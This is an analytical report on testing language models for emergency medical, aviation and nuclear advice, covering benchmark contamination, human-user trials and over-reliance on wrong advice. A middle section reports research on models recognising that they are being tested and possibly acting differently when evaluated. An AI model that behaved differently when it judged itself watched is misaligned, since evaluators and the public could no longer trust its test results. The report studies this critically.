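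In March 2025 Xu, Zhao and Huang tested eight models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on the same 48 cases. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, the models chose the right urgency level 76.8% of the time. They apparently had to choose among four levels, which is harder than sorting cases into two groups. The models missed nearly a quarter of the cases, so they can't have memorised the whole answer key, though partial memory could still have helped.

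The study also shows how much similar cases can help. In a second condition, each model read the other 47 vignettes with their answers before it judged the remaining one. Triage accuracy rose to 86.2%, while diagnostic accuracy rose only from 89.8% to 91.7%. Across the 384 answers, these percentages imply that cases rated as too mild fell from 42 to 21 and cases rated as too urgent fell from 47 to 32. (The summary reports that over-triage increased, but it is measuring over-triage as a share of the errors.)

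From the solved cases, the models probably learned the two internists' cutoff between seeing a doctor within a day and within a week, but they seem to have learned little about diagnosis. A clinic that uses the same cutoff would benefit from this, but elsewhere the higher score would be misleading.

Researchers have reused a set of 45 vignettes published in 2015 for even longer. AcuityBench includes them, and *Computer-assisted diagnosis* has a public appendix with all 45 and their scoring. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* chose cases from this set partly because earlier studies had used them.

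Reusing cases makes results easier to compare, but it also puts more copies of them online. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, GPT-4 diagnosed 44 of the 45 cases correctly and the physicians 41. According to the study, the physicians didn't know the vignettes or the articles they came from, but only OpenAI could have checked whether GPT-4 had seen them in training.

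### Accidents with famous endings

Scenarios based on famous accidents have a more obvious problem, because any large model's training data probably included how the accidents ended. *TEAM-SimHRA* replays two of them, Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, to study how control-room crews fail. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays three operators in each accident under their real names. In each round, the program presents the next plant events from the historical timeline, and the operators respond in turn.

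The real crew at Three Mile Island took about 138 minutes to correct its misreading of the reactor. In the simulated runs that met all the researchers' criteria, the delay averaged 134.8 minutes. The match is less impressive than it looks because each round represents about ten minutes, and every usable run produced a delay of between 130 and 140 minutes.

A hidden moderator also kept the operators close to the historical record. After each round, it checked whether they had behaved as the real people did at that stage. If an operator reached the right diagnosis too early, the moderator sent them a private note to steer them back. For Three Mile Island, the reported intervention rates were 22.5% for operators who were too rational and 18.1% for those who escalated too soon. Such a moderator would be expected to produce a delay close to the historical one.

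The model's prior knowledge of the Three Mile Island accident could have affected the results in either direction. Knowledge of the stuck valve might lead to an early diagnosis, while knowledge of the whole story might lead the model to repeat the crew's mistakes. The researchers attribute the early diagnoses to a general tendency of language models to act too rationally, but prior knowledge would explain them equally well. It isn't among the four limitations they list.

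Only 10 of 23 usable runs for Three Mile Island and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl met all the criteria. The other runs failed on one unstable measure, the share of incorrect procedural decisions, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

*TEAM-SimHRA* doesn't test advice, but a test of advice based on the same accident would have a worse problem, because a model could name the stuck valve by recognising Three Mile Island, without reasoning from the instruments. Designers could reduce this risk by changing the names, the plant and the fault so that the remembered answer would be wrong.

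### How researchers look for contamination

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer exposure from a model's answers.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a widely used medical test, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. They reasoned that a model that had used medical reasoning to reach its answers should do about as well as before.

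All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers, although the paper's text and table differ on which drop belongs to which model.

The drop is large, but contamination is only one possible cause. A model might have memorised the original answer, or it might have learned from thousands of other questions which answer usually goes with such symptoms. The altered question is also harder, because the model has to reject every option instead of recognising a good one. No physicians took the altered test, so the study can't show how much of the drop comes from the added difficulty. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, and newer models may have smaller ones still.

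Whatever its cause, the result matters for emergencies. If the list of treatments for the man with the peanut allergy left out adrenaline, the correct answer would be that none of the options is adequate. A model that chose the antihistamine would be picking the most familiar one. Flight crews face a similar problem when no checklist fits the emergency.

**Changing surface details.** A tester can change a patient's name and age, reorder the options or move the leak from generator B to generator C. If the score falls, the model was probably relying on the original wording. It is hard to change such details without also changing the correct answer, which is why Fraile Navarro and colleagues had to replace some of their patient-style rewrites. A model may also remember a case well enough to recognise it despite the changes.

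**Comparing old and new cases.** If a model does much better on cases published before its training data ends than on equally difficult later ones, it may have memorised the older cases. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* found that language models scored 67.6% on newly built vignettes and 57.8% on traditional ones, the opposite of what we would expect from simple memorisation.

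The mix of cases accounts for this. The models did worse on the new vignettes than on the traditional ones for emergencies (50.0% against 66.7%, a difference that could be due to chance) and self-care cases (6.2% against 18.7%). They did better only on the cases in between. With equal numbers of each kind of case, they would have scored about 50% on the new vignettes and 58% on the traditional ones. The new cases may be harder, so that gap isn't evidence of memorisation either.

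Comparing different models on the same cases doesn't solve the problem. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* tested 21 models on 29 cases from a January 2025 update of an online medical manual. Some of the models came out before the update and others well after it. But the later ones, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro, are also more capable, so a higher score could come from either that or having seen the cases in training. Serious reactor accidents are also too rare to supply a useful number of new cases.

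To check for verbatim recall, a tester can give a model the first half of a vignette and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A close match is strong evidence that the vignette was in the training data, but a failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn an answer without retaining the wording, and some developers train their models not to reproduce long passages.

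### Defences and the cost of secrecy

The simplest defence is to write new scenarios for each round of testing. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* did this with 50 new vignettes, including borderline cases and atypical ones with misleading clues. A model can't have seen the exact wording of a new scenario, but the scenario may still describe an emergency covered in urology textbooks, such as testicular torsion, which was in this test. That isn't a problem if the aim is to find out whether a model can handle the emergencies that hospitals usually see.

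A designer can also put a marker string, a unique run of random characters, in every test file. Developers can then filter the files out of their training data, and testers can check whether a model reproduces the string. The method depends on developers' cooperation and fails if someone copies a scenario without the marker. It would now be too late to add markers to the 48 vignettes.

For plants and aircraft, altered configurations are probably the most useful defence against memorised manuals. A designer could take the Idaho scenario, add a fourth steam generator, change the pressure at which emergency injection starts and give the model a procedure with the new values. A model that used the remembered values would fail. The test would measure whether the model follows the procedure it is given, as it would need to after a plant revised one. Engineers would have to check that the altered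 plant could exist, or a model might fail because it detected something impossible.

Keeping scenarios private offers the broadest protection against a model having seen the exact question, but it makes the results much harder for outsiders to check. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had hidden their vignettes, nobody outside the team would have known that the widely quoted 51.6% came from two patients. Outsiders also could not have disputed the answer for the asthma case or tried other prompts. Answer keys can also contain errors, as those for *Pre-Flight* and HealthBench Professional did. If the key is hidden, a hospital has to trust that someone else checked it for errors.

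Scenarios are also hard to keep secret. Whenever a tester runs a private scenario on a company's model over the internet, the company receives the question, though not the answer key. A contract can forbid the company to train on the question, but outsiders can't easily check whether it complies.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the current scenarios private, let independent experts inspect them and the answer key, and publish everything when the next round replaces them. Until then, the testers could disclose the number of base scenarios, who set the key and how often those people agreed. Everyone else could check the full test only after publication, when the hospital may already have bought the model.

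### Models that recognise a test

Even a scenario that no model has seen can look like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, mostly chats and coding sessions. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each. Possible questions included whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world.

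Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so today's models can probably do better.

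These scores show how well models can recognise a test when asked directly, but not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or act on it. Part of the signal came from the writing style of the model in the record. All the judges tended to rate conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models.

Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in one kind of safety test. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's safety because the model seemed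 to recognise the evaluation.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that a model's skill at spotting tests doesn't determine whether it acts on that recognition or how well it can control this. A high detection score is therefore a reason to check for a change in behaviour, but doesn't prove there was one.

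None of these findings concerns emergency advice. Li and colleagues used tests of subjects such as coding, general knowledge and harmful requests. But many emergency tests are easy to recognise because they contain things a real emergency wouldn't, such as four lettered options at the end of a patient's message or a cockpit control labelled "submit". A model that recognises a test might be more careful because its answer will be marked, or less careful because no real patient or aircraft is at risk.

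Recognition is probably a smaller threat here than in tests of whether a model will misbehave, because a model that is trying to help has no obvious reason to advise a real patient differently, but this is a guess until someone measures it. Researchers could start with the vignettes that Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote in a patient's style. They could ask models which version of each case looks like a test, then compare the urgency of the advice, keeping the form of the answer the same. They would need several versions of each case to separate the effect of recognition from that of the wording.

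## Experiments in which people use the model

In most of the tests so far, the model receives an expert's description of the emergency, and the score depends only on its answer. In a real emergency, someone has to ask for the advice and then act on it. If the sister of the man who reacted to peanuts turned to a chatbot, she would have to describe his condition, including the peanuts and the hives, read the reply in time, judge whether to trust it, and inject the adrenaline. If she managed each of these four steps 85% of the time, and success at one didn't affect the others, he would get the right treatment only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52), even if the model never made a mistake.

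### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The levels were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario could indicate.

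In one scenario, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also includes irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to decide what to mention. They were asked which service they needed and which conditions had led them to choose it.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

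| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their normal sources | 47% | about the same as people with a model |

The control group's 47% comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. People with a model were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing the level of care. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

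The loss was much larger for conditions than for the level of care. Alone, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, so someone who followed their advice perfectly would still have been wrong in almost half the cases. Llama 3 had no statistically significant lead over its users here. Poor communication between people and models therefore explains most of the failure to name conditions, but a smaller part of the failure to choose the right service, which matters more in an emergency. According to the Bean and colleagues summary page, people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The result for conditions supports this, but the groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care.

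### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers searched the conversations and found that the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. On average, then, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell by about 26 percentage points before people saw the models' replies, and by at least another 34 points when people read the replies and wrote their answers.

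The transcripts show plausible causes for both losses. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, users left important information out of their first message, and they added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One user with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors ask for these details because patients don't know which symptoms matter.

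The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another two, a model focused on a term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one reply, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

People had trouble picking out the right condition even when the model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did little better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, describes how a long reply that mixes self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions makes it hard for a lay reader to find out what to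 do now.

Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but one detail may explain the different advice. Only the person who was told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light needs urgent attention even if it didn't start suddenly.

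People didn't necessarily notice that the model had failed to help them. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions, although they had done no better. Two users said they had trusted the model partly because of its manner, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The study has two main limits. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they had less reason to persist than someone with real chest pain, though they were also calmer. The researchers also collected the data between August and October 2024, with models that are now several generations old. A newer model could reduce the first loss by asking better questions and the second by naming one clear action. Whether current models do this well enough to beat a search engine is still unknown.

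A larger Chinese trial should help to answer this, although its results don't appear to be public. According to Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, it has 6,360 participants. People in the model group answered a question unaided and then again with DeepSeek V3 or R1, while a comparison group used a search engine. One exclusion rule could favour the model, because the researchers drop people in the model group who finished in under six minutes, but people in the search group only if they finished in under three. If hurried people make more mistakes, this removes more of them from the model group.

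### Exam questions and simulated users

Trials with a thousand people are slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper substitute. Bean and colleagues tried two.

The researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA exam questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of the mismatch is noise, because a few conditions had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, so one wrong answer changed the score by about 17 percentage points. But the gap between the exam scores and the users' scores is far too large for noise to explain.

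The other substitute was a simulated user. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. They ran 300 of these conversations.

The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well below the 94.9% that the models averaged alone. The simulation therefore reproduced part of the loss, but real people scored far lower than the simulated users. On the level of care, the simulated users scored 57.3%, about the same as the models alone, so the simulation showed no loss on that measure.

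The simulated users also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

A simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find difficult, but this one barely did. The simulated scores were weakly related to the human ones for the level of care and unrelated for conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even at the most favourable end of their margins of error, the human score rises by 0.62 points for each extra point in the simulated one.

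One likely reason is that a model told to act as if it has no medical knowledge still has it. That knowledge may lead it to include a relevant detail, such as the sudden onset of a headache. It also reads every line of the reply. Scripting a patient's answers in advance, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose, would show whether a model asks the right questions, but not whether a frightened person would answer them properly.

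Developers have kept using simulated patients anyway. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (November 2026), an evaluation of emergency triage tools, GPT-5.2 ran one of the tools, played its patient and acted as the automated judge. People also evaluated the tools' output for 40 vignettes, but a model still played the patient. Such a set-up can expose gross faults with little effort, such as a tool that never asks about breathing. It is a poor basis for claims about how the public would fare, especially when the same model plays both patient and adviser and may phrase things the same way in both roles.

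### Twenty-three pilots and two assistants

In the cockpit experiment by Arnold and colleagues, the users were trained pilots with little time to type. Each of the 23 volunteers flew a simulated Beech G36, a single-engine aeroplane, from the mountain airport in Telluride, Colorado. The researchers modelled the flights on two real accidents. They set the temperature to 39°C, which thins the air and weakens the climb, and loaded the aircraft to its maximum weight.

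On the engine-failure flight, the engine lost some power before take-off. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The aircraft could barely climb, so pilots had to abandon the take-off, and any who tried to leave the ground failed.

On the mountain flight, the engine worked normally, but a light wind made it tempting to use a runway that slopes uphill towards a canyon. Taking off in the opposite direction was safer. Pilots also had to set the flaps to "up", which goes against habits learned in most training aircraft, and then keep climbing slowly without pulling the nose too high. They had two attempts and passed if they reached 14,500 feet.

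The researchers randomly assigned each pilot to either LISA, an assistant they had built, or Claude 3 Opus, a language model connected to a document search.

| | Claude 3 Opus | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Language model with a document search | Rules and machine learning applied to past accident reports |
| Live flight data | None mentioned; the prompt named the aircraft and the airports | Position, airspeed, engine speed and other readings |
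| When it gives advice | When the pilot asks, by voice or text | Whenever it detects a danger |
| Passed the engine-failure flight | 0 of 11 | 80% |
| Passed the mountain flight | 4 of 11 | 100% |

Every pilot who had the language model took off with the failing engine and crashed. A pilot who hasn't noticed the low reading has no reason to ask about it, and a model without the flight data can't alert the pilot to it. The crashes therefore show that a question-and-answer assistant is badly suited to this kind of emergency, even when its knowledge is sound.

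The two crashes that Arnold and colleagues attribute to the model happened on the mountain flight. By then, nine of the 11 pilots in that group had stopped using the model. The other two asked it about the flaps, and it gave them the usual advice for training aircraft, which was wrong for this one. Both lost control and hit the ground. The correct setting was in the aircraft's 419-page handbook, one of the documents the model could search.

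The wrong advice made things worse by confirming a mistake that the pilots were already inclined to make. It's less certain that the advice caused the crashes, because five of the nine pilots who didn't consult the model also crashed. The paper describes the advice in one place as leading directly to the crashes and in another as contributing to them. No group flew without an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether pilots did worse with the model than they would have alone.

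LISA's success is harder to interpret than the figures suggest. Its developers also designed the flights, and it works by comparing the current flight with past accidents. The flights copied past accidents, and the paper describes no step to keep those accidents out of LISA's archive. In one recorded flight, LISA warned against the dangerous runway and reminded the pilot about the flaps, which were the hazards the researchers had built into the scenario. This resembles contamination, in that a tool built from old accidents did well on the same kind of accident. That is useful because accidents do recur, but the flights don't show how LISA would handle an unfamiliar one.

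The gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance, even with only 23 pilots. The larger concerns are that all the flights used one aircraft and one airport, and that private pilots were over-represented. There were 11 pilots in the other group, which leaves 12 for the LISA group, but the reported 80% can't come from 12 pilots. The paper counts only pilots who agreed to fly, so two members of the LISA group may have refused. If so, the results leave out people who made a choice the researchers call natural and safe.

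### Junior anaesthetists who did better with help

*Bridging the experience gap* (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that a model improved performance on written cases. The researchers randomly divided 32 junior anaesthetists at a Chinese hospital into two groups of 16. Everyone wrote plans for the same 20 cases, five of which were crises. One group worked alone. The other wrote an initial plan for each case, read advice from DeepSeek-R1 and then revised the plan. Sixteen senior anaesthetists also worked through the cases, and two experts scored the plans without knowing who had written them.

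| Score out of 100 | Juniors alone | Juniors with the model | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all cases | 61.7 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| Safety, all cases | 70.7 | 90.3 | 94.3 |
| Crisis management | 62.2 | 83.8 | 88.9 |
| Airway management | 66.5 | 78.5 | 91.5 |

These gains are large, including in the crises. The smallest gain was in airway management, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its reliance on skills that doctors learn through hands-on practice and pattern recognition. The juniors with the model didn't differ significantly from the seniors in overall accuracy, but the study was too small to show that they were equal, and the true gap could be as wide as 15 points.

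Some of the gain may come from the procedure, because the assisted juniors thought about each case twice and the others only once. The reported times are also puzzling, because both groups took about 33 minutes for 20 cases. That left the assisted group about 100 seconds per case to write a plan, consult the model, read its answer and revise the plan.

The gain is also less impressive because the unassisted juniors couldn't look anything up. Nor could the unassisted doctors in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). In that experiment, thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The cases were difficult but weren't emergencies. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their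 top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and GPT-4o powered both the simulated patients and part of the assistant.

When doctors may use their normal references, the benefit has been less consistent. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared access to a model with conventional resources for physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to Cusacovich and colleagues, GPT-4 made no significant difference to the physicians' reasoning, although it did well on its own. They also cite a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved performance on patient care tasks.

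For emergencies, the most relevant comparison for a language model is a good checklist. *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle Designs* (van Haperen, Kemper and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found 75% fewer critical omissions when teams in operating-room emergencies had a set of printed or digital aids. In *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, 24 teams of anaesthetists and nurses went through simulated crises such as cardiac arrest while researchers measured how closely they followed the essential steps. A trial could use the same scenarios to compare a checklist, a language model and both together. None of the experiments with language models described here included a checklist group.

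### Over-reliance on wrong advice

Yang and colleagues also put errors into the model's advice for five of the 20 cases. Two were wrong doses, such as milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold overdose. Two left out a serious reason not to give a treatment, and one misstated how long a drug takes to work. The assisted juniors caught 22 of the 80 errors they saw. The paper reports that the seniors caught 73 of 80, but it also says they worked without the model, so it's unclear how they saw the errors.

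The juniors' high average score hides this problem. They missed 58 errors in 320 plans. If each missed error had earned zero for safety, their average would have been at most 82, but it was 90. Either the markers gave partial credit to plans with a dangerous error, or the juniors sometimes failed to flag an error but didn't copy it. A safety-gated score, like the one in the cockpit tests, would have distinguished between these possibilities and might have made the model look much less helpful.

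Training doctors to use language models doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate a model's output. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them received correct recommendations for every case, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

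The physicians with correct advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The second group's average includes three cases with correct advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without a model, so it does not show how the physicians would have done on their own.

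Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Inexperienced people, who have the most to gain from an adviser, may therefore be the least able to notice its mistakes.

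However, doctors who agree with a wrong suggestion aren't always over-relying on it. Cusacovich and colleagues had their assistant produce suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. They matched hidden suggestions because the same cases mislead both doctors and models. The 17-point difference is therefore the better estimate of over-reliance, though it could be due to chance. Planted errors lack this overlap, and researchers choose how obvious to make them, so the rate at which doctors miss them can't be applied directly to a real model.

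### Distraction in a trauma team

Consulting a screen has a downside for a team, even if the advice is harmless. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) tested 41 final-year students in Finland, who worked in eight teams on 18 trauma scenarios. Short videos introduced the scenarios, and the students treated mannequins and answered questions. Four of the teams could use ChatGPT-4o mini on a laptop however they liked.

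The model did not improve the teams' answers. Averaged over the 18 scenarios, the teams without it were right 93% of the time and the teams with it 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. In three scenarios, all four teams with the model were wrong. One of these was about when a patient needs chest surgery after a drain is inserted, and all four teams without the model got it right.

Facilitators noticed that the students with the laptop talked less. They turned to the screen or read the model's replies in silence, and often accepted an answer without discussing it. On a five-point scale for teamwork, the teams without the model all scored 5, and the others scored 3, 3, 4 and 5. The facilitators knew which teams had the laptop, so their expectations may have influenced the ratings. The teams with the model were no slower overall, probably because reading replaced time they would have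 spent talking, so a test that measured only speed would have missed the drop in discussion.

It's hard to separate the effects of distraction and bad advice in this study. The students wrote in Finnish, and the small model made factual errors in that language. The researchers didn't save the conversations, so nobody can check whether the wrong answers came from the model. A current model would probably be more accurate, but the students would still have to stop and read its replies.

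Silence could do more harm in a reactor control room, where the crew reads steps aloud so that others can catch mistakes. The existing reactor studies can't show whether it does. NuHF-Claw, for example, had only a few student participants.

### Speaking up or waiting to be asked

A model that answers only when asked depends on the user to notice the problem. This approach failed completely in the cockpit when the engine lost power. It worked better for the junior anaesthetists, who read complete written cases, had to consult the model on each one and had no patient deteriorating in front of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that such models aren't yet suitable for guiding doctors through emergencies during an operation, and would limit them to planning, review and training.

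Unprompted advice can arrive in time, but it takes attention away from other tasks. The family doctors received suggestions without asking for them, and their consultations took 10.7% longer. That would rarely matter in a clinic, but a pilot just after take-off may not have the extra time.

The cockpit experiment can't show that interrupting is better in general, because LISA differed from Claude in its live data and method as well as its timing. A fairer test would give two copies of the same model the same instrument readings and let only one interrupt.

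Both flights also contained a serious danger, so the experiment could not show whether LISA would give false alarms on safe flights. *CARE-Bench* cites research on medication warnings in hospitals, many of which are inappropriate and which clinicians often override. A pilot who has received 20 unnecessary warnings may likewise ignore a correct one about the engine, so the test would need many flights on which nothing goes wrong.

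Some designs try to time the assistant's help. Schlichting and colleagues' assistant waits for a cockpit warning or a question. This limits interruptions, but the assistant wouldn't have caught the failing engine at Telluride, where the only sign was a low reading. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) instead adjusts a language model's guidance to the pilot's mental workload. The researchers compared it with random guidance and a baseline condition in a virtual reality preflight task with eight pilots. They report initial evidence that it helps manage workload, but a preflight check is a calm, predictable task.

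Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A model that asks more questions will miss fewer symptoms but give its advice later. A short, firm instruction is easier to follow in a crisis, including when it's wrong. Adding reasons lets an expert check the advice, but the pilots in the Telluride experiment complained that the language model was too wordy, and most of them stopped using it after a single flight.

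## Real patient records and trials in working clinics

Most of the tests so far used invented cases. To get closer to real emergencies, researchers can replay real records. They give the model only what staff had written down by a certain moment, then compare its answer with the staff's decision or with what doctors later learned about the patient. A replay puts nobody at risk, but it can't show whether the advice would have changed what staff did. Researchers can also use the model in live care, where staff see its advice while they can still act on it.

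### A second opinion on 76 emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the best-known replay. It used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and stopped each record at three points: triage by a nurse, assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, two senior physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, listed up to five possible diagnoses.

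An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains the scoring. Two other physicians read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. To disguise the source, the researchers reduced every answer to a ranked list of disease names with the abbreviations spelled out. When asked whether a person or a model had written a list, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

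The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model did best at every point, and its lead was largest at triage, when staff know least about the patient. At triage it was right about 51 patients, while the physicians were right about 42 and 38. With so few patients, the model's true accuracy at triage could be anywhere from about 56% to 77%. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission. The grading also involved much judgement, since the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists (kappa = 0.51).

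Both physicians in the comparison were internists, who mostly treat patients after the emergency department has admitted them. Emergency physicians might have done better at triage.

The models the study tested are old. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and most of the study's other experiments used o1-preview, which came out three months earlier. Current models would probably list the right diagnosis more often than these did.

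Replaying private records also largely avoids the contamination problem. The same team tested o1-preview on 70 published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which any model could have seen in training, and it gave the right or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of them. It scored about 21 points lower on the Boston patients at triage. Memorization could explain a little of that gap, but the more obvious reason is that published cases include test results, which triage notes lack. By admission, when the Boston records also included test results, the gap had shrunk to 7 points.

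### What a chart already contains

Even at triage, the model was given information that other people had already gathered and interpreted. It received the patient's age, sex, main complaint, means of arrival and first vital signs, along with the nurse's note, the nurse's urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis. At the second point, the record also included the emergency physician's history, examination and reasoning, plus laboratory and scan results. At the third, it included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan, so part of the model's task was to accept or reject that doctor's conclusions.

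The physicians read the same text as the model, so the comparison was fair. But the model scored 81.6% using information from everyone who had examined the patient.

The chart of the man who reacted to peanuts might read "wheeze, hives, blood pressure 80/50, ate peanuts 20 minutes ago". Somebody had already done most of the diagnostic work by looking under his shirt for the hives, measuring his blood pressure, asking what he had eaten and putting the findings together.

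Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Boston study and one of its graders, makes a similar point in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He considers the models very good at combining information a physician has selected and at taking a history in conversation, but poor at the rest of the diagnostic process, such as examining the patient, noticing hesitation in someone's voice or phoning other people for information.

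Some tests that replay patient records use a doctor's words in place of the patient's. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested older Claude models on 2,000 US emergency records. To represent a patient asking for advice at home, the researchers gave the models the "history of present illness" from each record. The Oxford study showed that a clinician's history is much more complete than what people type.

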